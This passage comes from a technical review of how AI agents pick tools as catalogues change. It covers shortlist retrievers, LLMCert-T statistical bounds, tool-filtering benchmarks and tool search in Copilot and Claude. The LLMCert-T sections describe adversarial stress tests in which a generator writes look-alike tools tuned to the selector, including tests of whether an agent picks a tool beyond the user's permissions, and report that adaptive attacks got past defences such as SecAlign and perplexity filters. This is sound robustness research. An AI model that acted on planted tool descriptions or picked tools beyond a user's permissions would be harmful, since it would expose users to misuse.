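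Repantis, Gawde and colleagues used the measure to train a small program that sets the length of each shortlist by going down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time and choosing when to stop. The program earns a reward if the right tool is on the list, and a larger one if the list is short. They then gave the shortlists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose exactly one tool for each of the 120 requests.

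| Shortlist | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was on the list | Right choice over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The 93.1% and 87.1% figures cover different requests, as did those for the Alibaba shortlists of five and 15 tools, although the abstract presents the gap as a sign that shorter lists help the model choose. The adaptive lists more often left out the right tool, mostly when BM25 hadn't ranked it first. Over all 120 requests, the model chose correctly 88 times when it was always shown five tools and about 86 times with the adaptive lists. The middle column can mean very little, as in the row for a single tool, where the model must choose the only tool on the list and can't get it wrong.

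The comparison is fairer on the 78 requests for which BM25 ranked the right tool first, because every method included that tool in its list. Claude chose correctly on about 75 of them with the adaptive lists and on 74 with five tools. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, it chose correctly on about 11 with the adaptive lists and 14 with five tools. The test gives little evidence that the extra tools caused Claude to choose wrongly. It does show that Claude can do nearly as well with a much shorter list, which saves tokens.

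Learning when to stop adding tools to the shortlist also requires a decent ranking. On another benchmark, where BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of requests, the program learned to show about 81 of the 100 candidates.

### Retrievers that learn from past use

Some systems rank tools partly by how an agent has used them before, which puts new tools at a disadvantage. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on records of an agent's successful runs. It estimates whether the agent will need each tool, based on the task, the agent's progress and the tool's past use. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as a phone and a music service. If a task needs R tools, the score is the share of them that the classifier ranks in the top R.

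To imitate a new service, the researchers removed all of one app's records from the training data and then tested the classifier on tasks for that app. Its score averaged 0.377 over five apps, compared with 0.836 when the training data included them. The two untrained methods scored slightly lower, at 0.328 for a dense retriever and 0.281 for BM25.

Adding the record of one successful run raised the score by 0.43 for the phone app, which has 30 tools, but lowered it by 0.13 for the music app, which has 91. Levy and colleagues suspect that a single record makes the few tools it contains look popular and all the others look useless. The music app had only 17 test tasks, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

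Renaming a tool can do as much damage as adding one, because the classifier looks up past use by name.

| Change to the tool names | History carried over to the new name | History lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | not applicable |
| Different capitalisation, without underscores | 0.794 | 0.552 |
| Synonyms | 0.792 | 0.364 |
| Meaningless codes | 0.794 | 0.552 |

Renaming tools did almost no harm when the history was carried over to the new names and the classifier also had the tools' descriptions. A version that had only the tools' names scored 14 points lower when those names were replaced with meaningless codes, even with the history carried over. When the history was lost, synonyms did the most damage because they contained words that the classifier associated with other tools. A host that renames tools when their names clash could easily lose the history.

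Deleting half of the tools that a task didn't need raised the score slightly, from 0.793 to 0.846. The researchers take this as evidence that the scores don't depend on irrelevant options. But the result follows largely from the classifier's design, because it scores each tool separately and the right tools move up when the ranking contains fewer wrong ones.

*Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) reports that tools without a usage history are at a similar disadvantage in ordinary retrieval. Adding examples of past requests to tools' searchable text made the retriever less likely to find tools without examples. Presumably, the examples make used tools match more requests, so unused tools rank lower even though their own text hasn't changed.

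Levy and colleagues also had the classifier replace GPT-5.4 in drawing up shortlists for a working agent. The agent completed an average of 27.1% of 24 tasks with the classifier and 29.2% with GPT-5.4. Judged by the majority result over repeated runs, three tasks went from success to failure and two from failure to success. Some of these changes are run-to-run noise, since two runs with GPT-5.4's shortlists ended differently 7% of the time.

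### A before-and-after test

A benchmark with a fixed catalogue gives one ranking per request, so it can't show which correct tools would stay on the shortlist if new tools were added. Two retrievers may both have a recall at 5 of 84%, but if one usually ranks the correct tool first and the other usually ranks it fifth, a single new look-alike could sharply lower the second retriever's recall and leave the first's unchanged. Measures such as nDCG partly reflect this difference, but they don't show how many new tools will score above the old ones, which depends on what people add.

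Comparing average recall before and after an addition is more informative than comparing an agent's average accuracy, at least for some retrievers. If a retriever scores each tool independently of the others and nobody removes a tool, an addition cannot bring an old tool onto the shortlist. For requests with one right tool, the drop in recall then equals the share of requests whose right tool fell off the shortlist. With BM25, an addition can also bring an old tool onto the shortlist, so gains on some requests may offset losses on others. The same is true of agents that write their own searches, as in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

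A direct test would keep the requests, the retriever and the selector fixed and change only the catalogue. The added tools should come from real histories, such as the published versions of MCP servers that Liu and colleagues collected, because tools picked at random will rarely be plausible alternatives to the right one. The experimenter would label the new tools in advance, run the selector repeatedly, and record the retriever's full ranking with each catalogue.

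When a new tool displaces an old one from the shortlist, the selector gains one option and loses another. Two artificial shortlists can separate these changes, one that adds the new tool without removing the old one and one that removes the old tool without adding the new one. All the shortlists should keep the remaining old tools in the same order.

| Shortlist given to the selector | What a different choice from the old shortlist would mean |
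|---|---|
| The old five tools, run again | Run-to-run noise |
| The old five and the new tool | The selector reacts to the new tool |
| The old five without the displaced tool | The selector reacts to the loss of the old tool |
| The actual new shortlist | Both changes together |

If the agent stops finding Ana's invoice only when "search_email" is missing from the shortlist, the developer can fix the problem with a longer shortlist or a better retriever. If it also fails when "search_email" and "create_invoice" are both on the shortlist, a longer one won't help, and the developer should look at the selector or the wording of the definitions.

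## Statistical bounds for tool pools that keep changing

A developer can rerun an agent's tests when someone adds a tool such as "create_invoice", but can't list every tool that other people will publish next year. Yeon and colleagues address this with a statistical method called LLMCert-T. They define a random process that adds tools, draw many samples from it, and calculate a bound on how often the agent still chooses acceptably.

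They define distraction as a change in the selected tool caused by additions to the pool (their word for the catalogue). This is a selection shift, but LLMCert-T scores whether the choice is acceptable, not whether it changed. An agent can therefore be distracted and still pass if it switches to an equivalent tool, or fail without being distracted if its choice was already wrong. With nothing added, the four models they tested chose correctly 71 to 77% of the time, so even a model that ignored every added tool would fail about a quarter of its trials.

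### How a trial works

A trial starts with one request and a pool of 300 tools. A language model, the generator, writes up to five new tool definitions and adds them to the pool. The retriever then shortlists ten tools, the selector picks one, and another language model judges whether the choice is acceptable. If it isn't, the trial ends as a failure. Otherwise the generator writes new tools that take the selector's last choice into account, and the next round begins.

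The agent passes only if it gets through all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each test, which could have required 10,000 choices, but a typical test took about 4,200 because many trials ended early.

The ten rounds of a trial depend on each other, so the whole trial counts as a single pass or fail.

### What 180 passes in 1,000 trials show

In each of the two hardest tests, Llama 3.1 8B passed about 180 trials, or 18%. Another 1,000 trials would give a slightly different count, so Yeon and colleagues report a Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. The upper bound for x passes in n trials is the rate p that solves

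Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x.

The left side is the probability of seeing x passes or fewer if the true rate is p. If Llama's true rate were 22%, it would pass 180 trials or fewer only about 0.1% of the time. At 20% the probability is about 6%, and at 20.1% it is 5%. The upper bound is therefore 20.1%, because at any higher rate the probability of a result this low would be less than 5%.

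Scholz (2007) shows in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* that the solution to the equation is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

Statisticians call this bound exact because, whatever the true rate is, the method produces a bound above it at least 95% of the time. Approximate methods give tighter bounds but can fall short of 95% for some rates. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) examines this trade-off in detail. With 1,000 trials, the exact bound is only slightly looser here, since the usual approximation gives 20.0%. The number of trials matters more. With 18 passes in 100 trials, the exact bound would be about 25.5%, while 360 in 2,000 would lower it only to 19.5%.

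Developers can use the same method for their own stability tests. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is roughly 3/n, which Scholz calls the Rule of Three. So if an agent keeps its choice in all of 300 independent trials, a developer can be 95% confident that it changes its choice less than about 1% of the time on requests and tool additions like those in the test.

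The bound allows for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes by the judge. Human annotators checked 200 outcomes and agreed with the judge on 186. Yeon and colleagues calculate that removing the judge's false passes would lower the two bounds from 0.20 to 0.18 and 0.15. But the judge also failed some acceptable choices. Correcting for both kinds of mistake would leave the first bound at 0.20 and put the second at about 0.18, though these error rates come from only 40 outcomes per test.

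### Why the study reports an upper bound

An upper bound on accuracy is the cautious choice for showing that an agent is weak. Even at the upper bound, Llama passes only about a fifth of these trials, far below its accuracy on the original pool, so bad luck in the sampling can't explain the gap.

Showing that an agent is safe requires a lower bound, which for 180 passes is about 16%. A high upper bound doesn't show safety, because it only limits how well the agent can do. An earlier version of the work, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, reported lower bounds and presented them as the agent's worst-case performance.

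### Results on five tests

The table gives the upper bounds for Llama, with Gemma 3 4B as the generator. The first set of tools comes from BFCL and the second from web services described in the OpenAPI format.

| Test | To pass, in every round | BFCL tools | OpenAPI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor Selection | The agent picks a suitable tool despite plausible ones that can't do the job | 0.20 | 0.19 |
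| Top-N Saturation | A suitable tool stays on the shortlist despite near-copies | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Privilege Escalation | The agent picks a tool within the user's permissions | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Abstention Trigger | The agent picks a suitable tool instead of declining | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Intent Shifting | The agent picks a tool for the exact request, not a related one | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Llama's accuracy on the original BFCL pool was 0.77, so Intent Shifting reduced it little, if at all. The bounds for the two hardest tests were also near 0.20 across the other pairings of selector and generator. Yeon and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to the added tools' descriptions. Selectors mostly avoided tools that were only related to the request, but often chose tools whose descriptions claimed high quality. Similarly, Anand and Chattaraj found that most of the look-alikes hosted models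 wrongly chose were advertised as more powerful.

### With the right tool always on the shortlist

To separate the retriever's errors from the selector's, Yeon and colleagues ran a forced-inclusion test that always put the right tool on the shortlist. The upper bound rose from about 0.20 to 0.43.

So the retriever causes a good part of the damage, but a perfect retriever would not have fixed this agent, because more than half of the trials still failed when the right tool was on the selector's list. The 23-point gain may not be the retriever's exact share of the failures, since forcing the right tool onto a list of ten also displaces another tool, possibly one of the added ones, which makes the selector's job a little easier.

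The length of the shortlist affects the two stages in opposite ways. On the OpenAPI tools, extending it from five to 15 raised the Top-N Saturation bound from 0.08 to 0.28, because near-copies had to fill more places to push out the right tool. The Distractor Selection bound fell from 0.23 to 0.17, presumably because more unsuitable tools reached the selector. This bound also varied with the type of retriever. It was 0.20 with a dense retriever, 0.10 with BM25 and 0.17 with a combination of the two.

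### Five defences

Yeon and colleagues then tried five defences on the two hardest tests, first with a generator that did not account for the defence and then with one that did. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to resist instructions hidden in the data it reads, and a perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

| Defence | Top-N Saturation | Distractor Selection |
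|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | 0.33 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.24 |
| Defended retriever | 0.45 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.19 |
| StruQ | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| Anomaly monitor | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.21 |

The defended retriever and the perplexity filter helped noticeably against near-copies until the generator adjusted to them. After that, no defence had a bound above 0.27 on either test. The figures before the arrows are more relevant to ordinary catalogue growth, because people who publish tools in good faith aren't trying to get past a filter.

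Replacing the single selector with a team of four agents gave bounds from 0.08 to 0.37 on Distractor Selection, depending on the software framework and how the agents communicated. The best team did better than any of the five defences, but its bound was still less than half of its 0.80 accuracy on the original pool.

### One round instead of ten

For Llama on Distractor Selection, the bound of 0.20 depends heavily on the number of rounds, the number of tools added in each, and whether the generator can adapt.

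| Added tools | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Ten rounds, ten tools per round | 0.09 |
| Ten rounds, five tools per round | 0.20 |
| Ten rounds, one tool per round | 0.39 |
| Tools developed against a different selector, then left unchanged | 0.35–0.47 |
| One round | 0.50 |
| One round, with two retries after seeing what the chosen tool returned | 0.70 |

A conventional test with a fixed set of added tools, run 100 times, gave an accuracy of 48%, in line with the single-round bound.

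Much of the drop from 0.50 to 0.20 comes from requiring success in every round. These bounds correspond to pass rates of about 47% and 18%, so roughly 38% of the trials that passed the first round also passed the next nine. A selector with a 90% chance of choosing acceptably in each of those nine rounds would pass all nine about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Reading 0.20 as the share of individual choices that are right would therefore badly underestimate the agent.

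Comparing one round with ten doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the longer trial also gives the agent more chances to fail. A cleaner comparison would add tools for ten rounds in both conditions and let the generator see the agent's choices in only one. Tools developed against other selectors did less damage than tools adapted to Llama, which is some evidence that tailoring matters.

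The single-round figure also changed a lot between versions of the study. The abstract of *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks* gives a lower bound of less than 20% after one round of adaptation, for attacks on retrieval and selection. The revised upper bound is 50%. The two versions may count rounds differently. With 1,000 trials, switching from a lower to an upper bound would move the figure by only about five points, so most of the difference must come from changes to the experiment. This is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

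### A stress test, not a forecast

LLMCert-T's bound applies only to the process that generated the added tools, and running more trials doesn't extend it to other processes. In this study, the generator wrote tools for one particular request and adjusted them based on the selector's last choice. Someone who publishes a calendar server doesn't know what Ana's colleague will ask for or which tool the agent picked yesterday, so the bound doesn't cover tools added this way.

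To forecast the agent's overall pass rate from this result, a developer would need to know what share of requests involve additions of this kind. If 1% did, and the agent passed 20% of those and 77% of the rest, its overall rate would fall from 77% to 76.4%. If half did, it would fall to 48.5%. LLMCert-T doesn't estimate that share, which probably varies greatly between a company's private catalogue and an open registry.

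Yeon and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary tools to the 300 in the OpenAPI pool while keeping the adaptive insertions. The Distractor Selection bound fell from 0.19 to 0.17 and the Top-N Saturation bound from 0.22 to 0.19. Both drops are small enough to be chance, which suggests the ordinary tools mattered much less than the adaptive ones. But most trials were already failing, so there was little room for further harm to show, and the test can't establish what adding ordinary tools would do by itself.

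The choice of models also limits the result. The four selectors, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B, are small models with downloadable weights. A hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested only on tools developed against other selectors, with bounds between 0.40 and 0.55. Current frontier models may do much better, since Claude Opus 4.8 rarely called the look-alikes that Anand and Chattaraj planted. However, those look-alikes didn't adapt to its choices.

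### Checking again when the pool changes

Each bound applies to one starting pool, so a substantial change to the catalogue requires a new bound. A full ten-round evaluation took about three and a half hours on four data-centre GPUs, which is too slow to repeat after every small update. Yeon and colleagues therefore propose a faster check that runs only the retriever, on a fixed set of requests, before and after an update. It measures how often the suitable tool drops off a request's shortlist and how much the shortlists differ overall. The full evaluation follows only if the change exceeds a threshold.

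The second measure is the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all tools on the two shortlists that appear on only one of them. If a new tool replaces one of ten, two of the 11 tools appear on only one list, so the distance is 2/11, or about 0.18.

This check can miss the failures that the forced-inclusion test exposed. Suppose a look-alike takes the last place on the shortlist for Ana's invoice, and "search_email" stays in first place. The check finds a small change and no lost tool, even if the selector now picks the look-alike every time. A developer could catch some of these failures by also running the selector a few times on each request whose shortlist has changed.

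## Trials of shorter and better-built tool lists

A developer can reduce distraction by showing the selector fewer tools, as long as the right one is still among them. In *ToolMenuBench*, Babu and Iyer (2026) compared six ways of building the list. They gave seven models multi-step tasks involving calendars, email, files and contacts. Software simulated every tool, so no task failed because a real service was down.

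### Six ways to build a list

Three of the methods use a contract for each tool that states its preconditions R, the facts that must be known before it can run, and its effects E, the facts known after it runs. If s is the set of facts known so far, the tool can run when R ⊆ s, and running it changes s to s ∪ E. The task is complete when s includes every fact in the goal.

*ToolChoiceConfusion*, an earlier study by the same researchers, works through the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The agent starts with the date, a description of the appointment and the new time, and the goal is an updated event. "update_event" needs the event's ID, which "search_events" finds. The methods would give the model roughly these lists for its first choice.

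| Method | First list for the dentist appointment |
|---|---|
| All tools | The whole catalogue |
| Keywords, top 5 | The five tools that share the most words with the task, which may not include "search_events" |
| Keywords, top 10 | The same, with ten tools |
| Preconditions hold | "search_events", "create_event" and anything else that could run now |
| Path to the goal | "search_events" and "update_event" |
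| Next step only | "search_events" |

The last method, which Babu and Iyer call causal minimal tool filtering, replaces "search_events" with "update_event" after the search returns the event's ID. The filter works out which tools could run now, which could run after those, and so on until a sequence reaches the goal. It then lists only the first tool in the shortest sequence.

### Results with 25 to 250 tools

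The main test used catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools, which included a mix of distracting tools. Each method had 630 runs, with 30 tasks for each combination of model and catalogue size.

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools shown per step | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 32.1% | 125 | 2.78 | 56,062 |
| Keywords, top 5 | 22.1% | 4.8 | 2.56 | 3,200 |
| Keywords, top 10 | 22.4% | 9.5 | 2.59 | 5,356 |
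| Preconditions hold | 24.0% | 26.0 | 3.40 | 13,522 |
| Path to the goal | 24.0% | 26.2 | 3.40 | 13,697 |
| Next step only | 85.7% | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1,125 |

Both keyword filters shortened the list drastically and did worse than no filter at all, so a short list isn't enough by itself.

The path method probably scored low because *ToolMenuBench* accepts any tool that may appear on some valid path, which seems to include nearly every tool that can run. *ToolChoiceConfusion* counted only tools on a shortest path. The model then had an average of 1.9 tools to choose from per step, and agents completed 99% of the tasks, the same share as when the model was shown only tools for the next step. Including tools for a later step seems to do little harm.

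With the last method, success varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task, GPT-OSS-120B completed 95.6%, Nova Premier 74.4%, Nova 2 Pro 67.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 62.2%. Since three models never failed, the filter evidently showed the tools that the tasks required. Sonnet's failures must have another cause, perhaps badly formed calls. That cause may also have lowered the scores for the other methods, so the 32.1% with all tools could partly reflect problems unrelated to the length of the list. This remains unclear because the paper breaks down results by model only for the last method.

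Babu and Iyer show the results by catalogue size only in a chart. They describe the last method as comparatively stable from 25 to 250 tools and say the full list and the keyword filters score well below it.

Six other tests each used one kind of distracting tool. With the last method, which performed best, success ranged from 84.4% when the added tools were useful only at a later step to 90.6% when they were near-duplicates. The kind of distractor could make little difference because the filter kept nearly all of them off the list. The paper breaks down results by kind only for this method, so it doesn't show which distractors do the most harm when the model sees every tool.

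### A filter that makes the choice itself

The rise from 32.1% to 85.7% is weak evidence about how models choose tools, because a model given a list of one tool has almost no choice to make. The filter receives a symbolic goal, an exact record of the known facts, and contracts that people wrote for this catalogue. A short program could use that information to find the right sequence of tools, leaving the language model only to fill in the inputs. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real agents may have incomplete contracts and an unreliable record of the known facts.

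In such a setting, though, the filter would completely solve the problem of irrelevant tools. A weather tool produces no fact that the dentist task needs, so it can't be on a shortest path to the goal, and adding it leaves every filtered list unchanged. Equivalent tools can still cause a switch, because the published procedure goes through the catalogue in order and skips any tool that leads to the same facts as an earlier one. A copy of "search_events" therefore changes nothing if it is at the end of the catalogue, but replaces the original if it comes first.

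The filter also depends on the contracts being correct. Suppose a look-alike tool's contract wrongly lists a date and a description as the only inputs needed to update an event. The filter would then find a one-step path to the goal and list only the look-alike, so the model couldn't pick "search_events" even if it detected the error.

### Fewer tools, but a worse choice

Listing only the tools whose preconditions hold surprisingly lowered success. This method never hides the right next tool, because that tool can always run. In *ToolMenuBench*, it removed about four fifths of the other tools, yet success fell from 32.1% to 24.0%. The drop was larger in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, from 83% with all 100 tools to 65% with about six. With 408 runs per method, run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain that 18-point gap.

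These drops are hard to reconcile with a model that satisfies regularity at every step.

The dentist example suggests a reason. "update_event" can't run until the agent has the event's ID, so the filter hides it at first. The list then contains "search_events" and "create_event" but no tool that could move an existing appointment, so the model may create a new one at 4 PM. This reverses the PDF example from the theory of consistent choice. Hiding the second step of a plan makes the first step look pointless, even though the filter would have shown the second step in time. A developer who hides tools until they can run should probably tell the model that more will appear later.

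### Contracts learned from documentation and past runs

Writing contracts by hand is impractical for a large catalogue that keeps changing, so Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models write them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best set, using each tool's documentation and records of which facts were known before and after past calls. With tool lists filtered by these contracts, four models completed an average of 98.0% of 102 tasks, compared with 99.0% with hand-written contracts and 77.5% with all 100 tools on the list. These averages exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because it failed nearly every task even with hand-written contracts.

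Opus did less well when it wrote contracts from documentation alone. With those contracts, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of the 283 steps, a wrong tool at 8.1% and no tool at 7.8%. With contracts that Llama wrote from the same documentation, the filter showed the right tool at only 60.4% of steps. One cause was that the documentation describes a calendar search as returning a list of events, while the next tool needs an event ID. The filter requires an exact match, so it misses a connection that a person would see.

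The study doesn't report how many tasks agents completed with documentation-only contracts. Opus's 45 failed steps would affect 44% of the tasks if each occurred in a different task, and about 15% if each affected task had three. Agents failed 22.5% of tasks with the full list, so a filter built from documentation could be better or worse than no filter.

The records of past calls closed this gap, but they came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. A newly published tool has no past calls, so its first contract would have to come from documentation. Babu and Iyer also supplied a fixed vocabulary of facts for the contracts, but independent maintainers of MCP servers don't share such a vocabulary.

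*ToolChoiceConfusion* gives another reason not to expect large gains everywhere. The models' average success rose from 83% with all 100 tools to 99% with the minimal filter, but the whole gain came from two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94% and Nova 2 Pro Preview from 83% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite had already completed every task with the full list, so the filter only reduced their token use and removed a few unnecessary steps.

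### Tools that the model loads on demand

Companies have mostly chosen a different approach, in which the model searches for tools as it needs them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes one version. Claude starts with a search tool and perhaps three to five frequently used tools. It writes a query and gets back up to five matching tools by default. Their full definitions are added to the conversation and stay there, so Claude can call the tools again without another search.

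In OpenAI's version, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, the model starts with a lightweight list of the available tools and looks up a tool's definition when it needs to use that tool. Adding a weather tool therefore still changes the model's input for every request, though it adds much less text than a full definition would. In Anthropic's version, the weather tool doesn't affect the input until a search returns it.

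Three companies have published comparisons between loading tools on demand and showing the whole catalogue. Anthropic reported its results in November 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026. Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a 2026 preview for its Foundry platform.

| Company and test | Accuracy with every tool | Accuracy with tools on demand | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal MCP tests, Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | Tasks, number of tools, number of runs |
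| Anthropic, same tests, Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | The same |
| OpenAI, 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, 36 servers, GPT-5.4 | Not given | The same as with every tool | The accuracy itself, results by task |
| Microsoft, after tuning the search | Not given | About 4% lower | Model, number of tools, how the tuning used the test requests |

Searching cut the number of wrong results by about half for Opus 4 and by two fifths for Opus 4.5. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether these improvements come from less distraction or from something particular to its tests, such as many tools with similar names.

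In OpenAI's test, token use fell by 47%, but accuracy did not improve. GPT-5.4 scored 67.2% overall on MCP Atlas. If accuracy in this test was close to that, up to a third of the tasks could have changed from success to failure, while the same number changed from failure to success.

Microsoft's figures show that an agent's accuracy can depend heavily on how well the search finds tools. On the ToolRet retrieval benchmark, Microsoft's search found only 40 to 46% of the needed tools in its top ten results, depending on the kind of tool, compared with 25 to 32% for standard BM25. The 40 to 46% figure understates the search's quality because ToolRet's labels leave out many equivalent tools. Microsoft then expanded each tool's searchable text with words that users might type, and the whole agent's accuracy rose by about 55%, to within about 4% of its accuracy with every tool listed. If both figures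 are relative, the agent started at only about 62% of its full-list accuracy. Searching reduced token use by more than 60% with 50 tools and by more than 97% with 1,000, so a developer might still accept a small loss of accuracy.

### From 40 tools to 13 in Copilot

In late 2025, GitHub cut the number of built-in tools initially given to the model in Copilot, its coding agent, from about 40 to 13. These 13 handle work such as reading and editing files, searching code and running commands. GitHub put the rest into four groups that the model can open, including one for notebooks and one for testing. It reported gains of 2 to 5 percentage points on software-engineering benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

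GitHub's post doesn't report the success rates behind these gains or the number of runs. If a benchmark had 500 tasks and success was near 70%, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be noise. The cause is also uncertain, because GitHub first credits the gain to three changes together, including a new way of choosing which groups to open, and later to the shorter built-in list alone.

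The new selection method compares the user's request with the text of every tool and shows the model the closest matches from the start. In GitHub's benchmarks, the model already had the tool it needed in view 94.5% of the time, up from 69.0% with the default list. In the other cases, it could still open a group of tools to look for the right one, but this took an extra step.

By April 2026, the core list had grown to roughly 30 tools, which covered about 88% of tool calls, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Curbs Token Use Ahead of Copilot's Controversial Usage-Based Billing Switch* (2026). The model had to load any other tool before using it.

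GitHub's later experiments measured mainly cost and speed. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, report that loading tools on demand cut a typical user's tokens per session by 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Anthropic's models. When they replaced Anthropic's word-based search with one that compares meanings, the "user error rate" for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 4%. They don't define this rate or say how many users took part. They also write that the new search improves task success, but they report no success figures.

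### Better tools and worse reviews

Copilot also reviews proposed code changes. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company's engineers replaced the reviewer's four tools for exploring code with three better-maintained ones from another Copilot product. At first, reviews in their benchmarks became more expensive and caught fewer problems.

The engineers traced this to instructions written for a general coding assistant. The agent searched broadly and read large parts of the repository, whereas a reviewer should start from the changed lines and look for specific evidence. After they rewrote the instructions, the agent made about as many calls but spent more of them on relevant code. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than with the old tools, at the same quality. Similar instructions did not bring the same benefit to Copilot's command-line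 version, where tasks are more open-ended.

GitHub doesn't disclose how far quality fell at first, which models it used or how many reviews it tested. The case still shows that a developer can't judge a tool list by its length or by the quality of its tools alone. The new tools returned different results from the old ones, so a change in how the agent worked was to be expected and isn't a failure of consistent choice.

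### Prompt caching

Prompt caching gives developers a separate reason to keep the tool list fixed during a session, since editing a tool definition makes the cached prompt unusable. Caldwell and U report that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price for most OpenAI models that support caching. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that the cached price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was cut to a twentieth of the normal input price in October 2026.

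Suppose a session has 15,000 tokens of tool definitions and 50,000 of conversation. If the provider has cached all of it and charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the next step costs as much as 6,500 ordinary tokens. A filter that replaces the tool definitions with a 500-token list shortens the prompt, but the provider must process the conversation again at full price, so the step costs as much as 50,500 ordinary tokens, nearly eight times the earlier cost.

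This cost doesn't appear in *ToolMenuBench*, where the model received the known facts at each step instead of a growing conversation. Its minimal filter would be cheaper even if the provider had stored every token of the full-list prompts, since a tenth of 56,062 is still about five times 1,125. This comparison doesn't apply to a coding agent that carries dozens of files in its conversation.

Loading tools on demand avoids the problem by adding new definitions at the end of the prompt. Anthropic explains that this leaves the beginning unchanged, so the stored work remains usable. Since September 2026, Anthropic has also let developers add tools or change their parameters partway through a conversation without losing the stored work, though this feature is still in beta.

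When a host edits the tool list, the resulting increase in the bill can be hard to notice. VS Code's *Diagnose prompt caching with the Cache Explorer* gives the example of a user who enables an MCP server between two turns, and advises choosing tools before the session starts unless the task requires the new server. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* also tells users not to change their tool configuration mid-session. With Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, a request also fails with an error if the host edits the tool list and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

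Caching makes prompts cheaper when the tool list stays the same, whether or not the model chooses well from it. A developer who keeps the same 100 tools on the list all day saves money and removes one cause of shifts in tool choice, but the long list still distracts the model.

### When hiding tools is worth the risk

Let h be the probability that the filtered list includes the right tool, a the model's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy with the full list. For requests with one right tool, the filter improves accuracy only if

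h × a > b.

Because a can't exceed 1, a filter can raise accuracy only if it shows the right tool more often than the model finds it unaided. A filter can easily do this for a model like Opus 4, which got 49% right in Anthropic's test. But if a model is right 95% of the time with every tool listed, a filter that hides the right tool in 5% of cases can't raise its accuracy, however short the list. The gains should therefore shrink as models improve. That fits the smaller gain for Opus 4.5 and the unchanged accuracy of GPT-5.4, although different companies ran those tests on different tasks.

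Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude's accuracy degrades beyond 30 to 50 tools, but gives no data. Zheng and colleagues found that 500 irrelevant tools caused almost no average loss with two OpenAI models. Both could be true if Anthropic's figure applies to tools that resemble one another, but the second result is a reason not to treat 30 or 50 as a general limit.

A model that can search again has a better chance than the formula suggests, because it can recover from a first miss if it detects that something is missing. In Anthropic's system, a search that matches nothing returns an empty result, so Claude can try other words, but a search that returns five plausible but wrong tools gives no sign of a miss. Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* says that loading on demand "works well for most tasks" and recommends that users make a service always available if they need it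 every time.

Filters also make the tool list depend on factors mostly unrelated to the request. Microsoft's system keeps each user's frequently used tools in view and drops those the user stops using. Two colleagues with the same permissions can therefore have different lists, and a week of heavy calendar use could change which tools the agent can choose from when handling Ana's invoice. With Anthropic's search, the list can be longer for the same request late in a conversation than at the start, because tools found earlier stay loaded.

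The tool list can change more abruptly in Copilot's command-line version. According to GitHub's *Tool search*, it may hold back tools once their number passes a threshold, and only with certain models. Connecting a small weather service could push the total over the threshold, and the agent would then have to search for "search_email", which was previously on its list. Changing to a model without tool search would put every definition back on the list. A user can exempt the mail server from this rule, which would keep its tools listed in both cases.

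A fixed core of common tools, with search results added at the end, limits these problems without removing them. It keeps the core in the same order and preserves the stored work, but the agent still depends on search to find rarely used tools, which are sometimes the most important, such as a tool for recovering a failed software release. *ToolChoiceConfusion* suggests a similar compromise, in which the minimal filter would show one tool by default and add others when a call fails or no path to the goal exists. Babu and Iyer have not yet tested this compromise.

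## What selection shifts imply for predicting an agent

A fixed core of common tools makes an agent's list steadier, but search results, permissions and new servers still change the rest of it. A developer who wants to know what the agent will do next month has only test results from last month's list. The argument against relying on those results alone runs as follows:

1. The developer tests the agent with one tool list, and people use it with another.
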